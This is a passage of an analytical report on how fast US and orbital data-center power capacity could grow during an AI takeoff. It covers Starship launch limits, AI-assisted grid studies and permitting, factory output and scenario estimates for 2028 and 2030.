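Orbit avoids most of the bottlenecks on the ground. It needs no gas turbines, large grid transformers, pipelines or air permits for generators, and factory workers do most of the work that electricians would do on a campus. But it needs rockets, launch sites, ground stations, and satellites in numbers that nobody has produced. A gigawatt would take about 8,300 AI1 satellites, or 160 a week for a year. SpaceX launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites between 2019 and March 2026, and the V2 Mini model of Starlink weighs about a third as much as an AI1. Solar cells are less of a problem if ordinary silicon is good enough, since Chinese factories already make hundreds of gigawatts of panels a year.

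Launch capacity is probably the tightest limit. By March 2026 SpaceX had ever put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit, enough for roughly half a gigawatt at AI1's weight. The Falcon 9 made its 126th flight of 2026 on December 4 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX launches 4 Earth-observing radar satellites, and 1 mystery spacecraft, to orbit*), but it is too small for this job, so putting data centers in orbit depends on Starship. According to Canales, Starship had reached orbit only twice by the start of December, and authorities have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year at three sites.

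| Starship launches in a year | GW at 10 kg per kW | GW at 14 kg per kW (AI1) | GW at 40 kg per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145, carrying 100 tonnes each | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 145, carrying 200 tonnes each | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000, carrying 200 tonnes each | 20 | 14 | 5 |
| 10,000, carrying 100 tonnes each | 100 | 70 | 25 |

The last row is SpaceX's stated goal of 100 GW a year, which would take about 27 launches a day with the current Starship. The company gives no date for reaching that goal.

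The first row is a generous estimate for 2030, because Falcon 9 took more than a decade to reach 100 flights a year and Starship also has to launch new Starlink satellites and missions for NASA. If half of 145 flights carried AI1 satellites, they would add about 0.5 GW. A range of 0 to 1 GW for 2030 seems reasonable. At the 84 GW a year that SemiAnalysis forecasts for US data centers, builders on the ground would add 1 GW every four or five days.

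A takeoff would make faster launches more valuable, but it would also make chips more valuable, so their owners would lose more while the chips sat idle waiting for a rocket. If packing, launching and testing a satellite took three months longer than installing the same chips in a finished hall, the owner would lose 5% of a five-year working life. Orbit would therefore appeal mostly to companies with more chips than they could power on the ground. To add even 10 GW a year, SpaceX would have to launch the current version of Starship about four times a day, roughly ten times the rate that authorities have cleared.

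## How much AI could speed up the buildout

Powering a data center involves information tasks (such as grid studies, design, permit applications and scheduling), factory production and physical work on site. Software already does some of the information tasks many times faster than people. AI has helped factories much less, and has helped the crews who wire substations very little. Most of the waiting is for equipment and construction, so making every information task ten times as fast would probably raise the data-center capacity that the United States adds in 2028 or 2030 by only about 13%.

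### Grid studies

FERC commissioner David Rosner wrote to grid operators that a study of a large group of proposed power plants had taken nearly two years, and that one program reproduced it in 10 days with largely similar results.

The program was SUGAR, from Pearl Street Technologies, and the original study was by MISO, which runs the grid from Minnesota to Louisiana. ESIG (2025), an association of grid engineers, published both organizations' answers to questions about the comparison. The baseline of about 600 days runs from the official start of the first of three study phases to that phase's final results, and excludes the later phases and any restudies. SUGAR built the models, found the overloads, selected upgrades using MISO's written rules and estimated their cost. Its results matched the original study 99.2% of the time.

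People at MISO and the companies that own the lines still check the results and look for better upgrades. They also do the later studies, which examine whether the grid stays stable after a fault and how a project affects neighboring grids. SUGAR is closer to conventional engineering software than to a chatbot, so newer AI systems might be able to do some of this work.

In regular use, the gain has been smaller but still large. MISO's *Answer of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, Inc* (2026), a filing to FERC, reports that MISO finished a first phase with SUGAR in a record 54 days, 11 times as fast as the 600-day baseline.

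The whole process has not sped up nearly as much. MISO's 2022 and 2023 study cycles fell behind schedule again under the automated process, according to RTO Insider's *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)*. *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026), a review of seven US grid operators for a clean-energy trade group, found no strong evidence yet that interconnection had become faster. Automation doesn't stop developers from withdrawing projects, and withdrawals force restudies. Equipment shortages, local permits and slow construction of grid upgrades now delay projects about as much as the studies do. Results look better at SPP, the grid operator for the central plains, which used automation to help study 340 GW in two years.

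Google's HyperQ tool is used for an earlier step at PJM. It checks that applications meet the requirements and flags errors. A Google-sponsored article in Latitude Media claims that HyperQ takes minutes to check applications of up to 6,000 pages, a job that normally takes weeks. PJM (2026) describes a more modest tool that finds sections needing further review and helps staff assess them. PJM expects HyperQ to shorten its studies but hasn't published a measured result. PJM will evaluate the tool during a study cycle that ends in 2028, according to its *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026).

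Even a perfect application checker would leave most of PJM's process unchanged. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) gives average times of 120, 183 and 152 days for the three phases of a recent cycle, or 455 days in total. The American Public Power Association reported that in-house software already automated parts of those studies and helped write the reports and agreements. Completing all three phases ten times as fast would save more than a year. But according to former FERC commissioner Allison Clements, plants built between 2015 and 2022 typically took around 22 months to start operating after their developers signed an agreement, up from 17 months for plants built between 2007 and 2014.

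### Permits and reactor licenses

An environmental impact statement, the most thorough federal environmental review, usually takes two to four years, according to the federal laboratory PNNL (2024). Most data centers on private land don't need one, but a pipeline or power line that crosses federal land may.

PNNL and OpenAI tested whether AI coding agents could draft sections of these statements. Nineteen experts wrote tasks based on 102 cases from published statements, according to PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). The agents searched the source documents, wrote a draft and revised it, but the drafts still needed human oversight. AI Productivity's *OpenAI and PNNL Build Benchmark for AI-Assisted Federal Permitting Drafts* reports that the agents could cut drafting time by up to 15%. If drafting took a third of a three-year review,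 that would save less than two months. TechInformed reported that the agents ran on models such as GPT-5. Newer models would probably save more time.

AI also helps with researching past reviews and sorting public comments. Testers of PNNL's PermitAI tools reported efficiency gains of around 50% in that research, according to Department of Energy slides. Another of the tools sorted public comments about as well as experts did in more than ten real cases. But the Northern Alaska Environmental Center pointed out that PermitAI doesn't track whether a court found a past review inadequate. An agency that copied a flawed review could finish its draft sooner and then be delayed a year or more by a lawsuit.

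In nuclear licensing, a tool made by the startup Everstar took one day to turn an existing safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of an NRC license application. The Department of Energy (2026) estimates that a team would need four to six weeks. The 208 pages made up a single chapter, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The tool also listed missing information. An expert who checked the output judged it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document," meaning a first draft.

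In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had a different tool write one chapter of a reactor safety document. Experts called the chapter an acceptable first draft and expected such tools to halve the effort of writing these documents. Their estimate isn't based on a timed comparison, but it may understate the savings from current systems because the tool used GPT-4o, which was already an old model by then. Even with an instant permit, a reactor would still take about four years to build and test.

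### Design and factory output

Few published studies compare turbine or transformer design before and after engineers began using AI. Engineers can train a neural network on past simulations to predict the airflow around a new blade in seconds, while a full simulation may take hours. They can then try thousands of shapes and run full simulations only on the best. Similar methods can search for a transformer winding that meets a customer's limits on size and losses.

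Faster design currently does little to speed up delivery, because engineers can finish a transformer's design while the order waits for a factory slot. AI could help more by finding one design that suits many sites, or designs that avoid scarce parts.

In factories, the large gains so far come mostly from better organization. Mitsubishi aims to increase shipments by at least 30% by fiscal 2028, based on more than 1,000 suggestions from its design and manufacturing teams, Power Magazine reports. The most important is to build several turbines of the same model in a row. Mitsubishi also uses AI to schedule work in factories where up to a million parts can be in production at once. Each part goes through a different series of machines, and one late part can hold up a whole turbine, so better scheduling should help. But the company hasn't said how much of the 30% it expects from AI.

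Siemens Energy hopes to get perhaps one or two extra turbines from productivity measures, robotics and AI combined. If these are large turbines, that is 3 to 6% of the roughly 35 it makes in a year. GE Vernova credits its growth mainly to new machine tools, more workers and better-organized production. AI may well help factories more later, but these companies aren't planning on a large gain from it.

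### The critical path of a one-gigawatt campus

A campus opens when its slowest chain of steps is complete, which engineers call the critical path. Speeding up anything else doesn't change the opening date. If only information tasks become ten times as fast:

new length of a chain = other steps + information tasks ÷ 10

The table applies this to a 1 GW campus, using planning times within the ranges given earlier. The data halls take 12 to 18 months, so they are never the slowest part.

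| Route | Slowest chain today | Total today | Total with faster information tasks | What then sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Studies and agreement 24 months, substation design 3, transformers and breakers 30, installation and testing 3 | 60 months | 36 months | Transformers and breakers |
| Gas engines on site | Air measurements 12, permit review 9, public comment 1, installation 9 | 31 months | 27 months | Engine deliveries |
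| Combined-cycle gas plant | Turbine delivery 48, site work 18 | 66 months | 66 months | The turbine |

Studies and design for the grid connection shrink from 27 months to less than three, so making them instantaneous would save less than three more months.

For comparison, MISO reviewed a 1,000 MW load at Pontoon Beach, Illinois, in a fast-track study cycle in August 2025. The new $102 million substation is due in December 2028, 40 months after that review (MISO, 2025).

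A buyer could save as much time without AI by persuading the utility to order the transformers on the first day. The 30-month delivery would then overlap with the studies, and the campus would open after 33 months whether or not AI also sped up the studies.

AI would help much more if equipment were quick to get. If the transformers took only 12 months to arrive and the utility still ordered them after the studies, the grid connection would take 42 months today and 18 months if AI sped up the information tasks.

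For the campus with engines, AI cuts the permit review from nine months to one, but it can't shorten the year of air measurements that a large plant usually needs. With AI, the permit arrives after 14 months and the first engines after 18. Installing the engines takes another nine months, for a total of 27. If the state accepts existing air data or the plant qualifies for a simpler permit, the campus would take 27 months even without AI, so AI wouldn't save any time. A slow gas pipeline could also delay the campus.

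Developers of the combined-cycle plant can finish the permits and design while they wait for the turbine, so doing this work faster does not make the plant open sooner.

These figures describe one campus. If every campus finished its grid studies two years sooner, developers would order transformers sooner, and the factories would have a longer queue. The whole country would therefore gain less than a single buyer who gets ahead of the others.

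### How fast factories grow compared with demand

The table compares two measures of demand with the expansion plans of GE Vernova (from 20 GW a year in 2026 to 30 GW in 2030) and the engine maker INNIO (from 3.5 GW in 2025 to 10 GW in 2030).

| | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova's turbine output | 11% | 6.8 years |
| INNIO's engine output | 23% | 3.3 years |
| US data-center additions, SemiAnalysis forecast | 41% | 2 years |
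| Power for AI if computing stays on its recent trend | 140% | 9.5 months |

At these rates, GE Vernova's output would grow by 23% in two years and INNIO's by about half, while power for AI would grow almost sixfold if the trend continued. Even if AI doubled both companies' growth rates, their output would still grow far more slowly than power for AI.

AI companies can temporarily get more equipment than these rates suggest by taking a larger share of the total. Only about a fifth of the turbine capacity that GE Vernova has under contract is for data centers. If AI companies took all of it, their supply would grow about fivefold. But this increase could happen only once, and it would equal less than two years of growth on the trend.

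New suppliers, such as those now making engines for off-grid data centers, also let the whole industry grow faster than any one company.

### Three cases for 2028 and 2030

The estimates below are this report's own calculation, not a published forecast. They show how much data-center capacity the United States would add each year if a takeoff began in early 2027 and buyers wanted all the power they could get.

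| Case | Added in 2028 | Added in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help from AI | 30 GW | 60 GW |
| AI speeds up information tasks only | 34 GW | 68 GW |
| AI also raises output from existing factories | 37 GW | 76 GW |
| AI also directs robots that do skilled physical work | 39 GW | 115 GW |

Without extra help from AI, the calculation assumes that grid connections provide 18 GW in 2028, about the same as in 2026, and 20 GW in 2030. It assumes that on-site generation provides 12 GW in 2028 and 40 GW in 2030, so the total running on on-site power more than doubles each year on average. The combined figures of 30 GW in 2028 and 60 GW in 2030 are about 30% below SemiAnalysis's forecast of 42 and 84 GW, because many of the on-site plants are the first of their kind and several are already late.

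**Information tasks.** Faster paperwork could help projects that have equipment but lack a study or permit, though it wouldn't create more equipment. Permitting caused 29% of recent schedule changes for power plants in PJM, so the calculation assumes that AI recovers a third of the shortfall from SemiAnalysis's forecast. That adds 4 GW in 2028 and 8 GW in 2030.

**Existing factories.** The second case assumes that AI raises existing factories' output of every scarce type of equipment to 10% above current plans for 2028 and 30% above them for 2030. The 30% is generous, since it equals the total gain Mitsubishi expects from all its improvements by fiscal 2028. The factories would then supply enough equipment for 37 GW in 2028 and 88 GW in 2030.

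In 2030, however, there wouldn't be enough workers to install it all. Building data centers and their power plants takes about 230,000 people in 2026, by the estimate in the section on skilled workers. If that workforce grows 20% a year, it reaches 477,000 in 2030. If partial prefabrication also cuts the labor per megawatt by 30%, from 18,000 hours to 12,600, crews can finish:

477,000 workers × 2,000 hours a year ÷ 12,600 hours per MW ≈ 76,000 MW

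Full prefabrication would raise this to about 91 GW and remove the limit without any robots.

**Robots.** The third case adds only 5% to factory output in 2028, because few capable robots would be at work by then. It assumes that by 2030 robots remove the shortage of workers on site and let factories run more shifts, which raises factory output by another 30%. That gives 115 GW.

The calculation scales whole campuses so that it doesn't count shared equipment twice. If turbines and transformers both become 30% more plentiful, builders can finish 30% more campuses, not 60% more. Each turbine counts toward either grid supply or on-site generation, but not both. The calculation also assumes that data centers get the same share of each factory's output as they would without AI's help. If they outbid utilities for a larger share, the totals would rise, leaving less equipment for other customers.

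The three cases differ little in 2028 because customers have already ordered most of the large equipment for projects that will open that year. The 115 GW for 2030 is by far the least certain figure. If the robots came too late to affect it, the total would be 76 GW. If they doubled factory output instead of raising it by 30%, the total would be about 177 GW. All of these figures are far below the new capacity that AI would need worldwide if computing stayed on its recent trend.

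### Why the gains could be larger

AI might design equipment that needs fewer of the scarcest parts. A gas turbine that runs at a lower temperature can use simpler blades, which more foundries can cast. It burns more fuel, but Holbrook and colleagues think that accepting 30% lower efficiency is clearly worthwhile for an AI company if it brings power sooner. If AI could redesign the whole turbine around parts that ordinary foundries already make, it might increase production far more than better scheduling would.

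AI could also ease the shortage of skilled workers before robots are ready. A new worker with a camera and a headset could show an AI system a half-wired cabinet, and the system could explain the next step and check the result. If this worked, factories and building sites could use people with weeks of training for some jobs that now take years to learn. State licensing rules would limit this on building sites, but much less in factories.

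Spending could rise greatly as well. Delaying a gigawatt of data center capacity by a year can cost an AI company $15 billion, enough to build more than 30 factories like Hitachi Energy's $457 million transformer plant in Virginia. When the US government guaranteed aircraft orders and paid for many of the factories, production rose from about 6,000 planes in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944, doubling every year on average. Aircraft makers could take over car plants and hire millions of new workers, which would be harder for turbine makers today. But the example shows that heavy industry can grow much faster than 11 or 23% a year.

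Forecasters have also been too pessimistic about this industry before. Ontiveros and colleagues write that data-center developers got around the limits on turbine production far more easily than many feared, mostly by using engines and fuel cells from smaller companies.

### Why the gains could be smaller

Some steps take a fixed time no matter how well people plan them. Engineers usually rate concrete by its strength after 28 days, and transformer windings and the ceramic shells for turbine blades need days to dry. These times are short compared with a three-year queue, but they limit how many units a factory can make with the ovens and molds it has.

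Testing is a bigger problem for the new designs that could bring the largest gains. Insurers often want about 8,000 hours of operation, almost a year, before they treat a new turbine model as proven. An AI company could accept the risk and order hundreds before testing ended, but a flaw that appeared after six months could then shut down several campuses at once.

Liability will also keep people involved. If an engineer sets a protective relay wrongly, a short circuit can destroy a transformer that takes three years to replace, so utilities want a licensed engineer to take responsibility for the settings. Review time then limits the speedup. If AI writes a document instantly but an expert needs a fifth of the original time to review it, the work can go at most five times as fast. Regulators could rely on AI for more of the checking once it has a good record, but building that record takes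 time.

AI also makes it easier for a project's opponents to write long technical objections that an agency has to answer. Because AI makes grid connection applications cheaper to prepare, grid operators may also receive more speculative ones. They could discourage these by requiring higher deposits, but they would have to change their rules first.

Manufacturers that fear overbuilding may also not use all the capacity AI adds. A manufacturer that could produce 30% more from the same factory might instead cut overtime or delay an expansion, unless customers committed to buying the extra output.

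Manufacturers' output targets should give an early sign of which side is right. If AI is making factories much more productive, companies will raise their targets for 2028 and 2029 without ordering many new machines.
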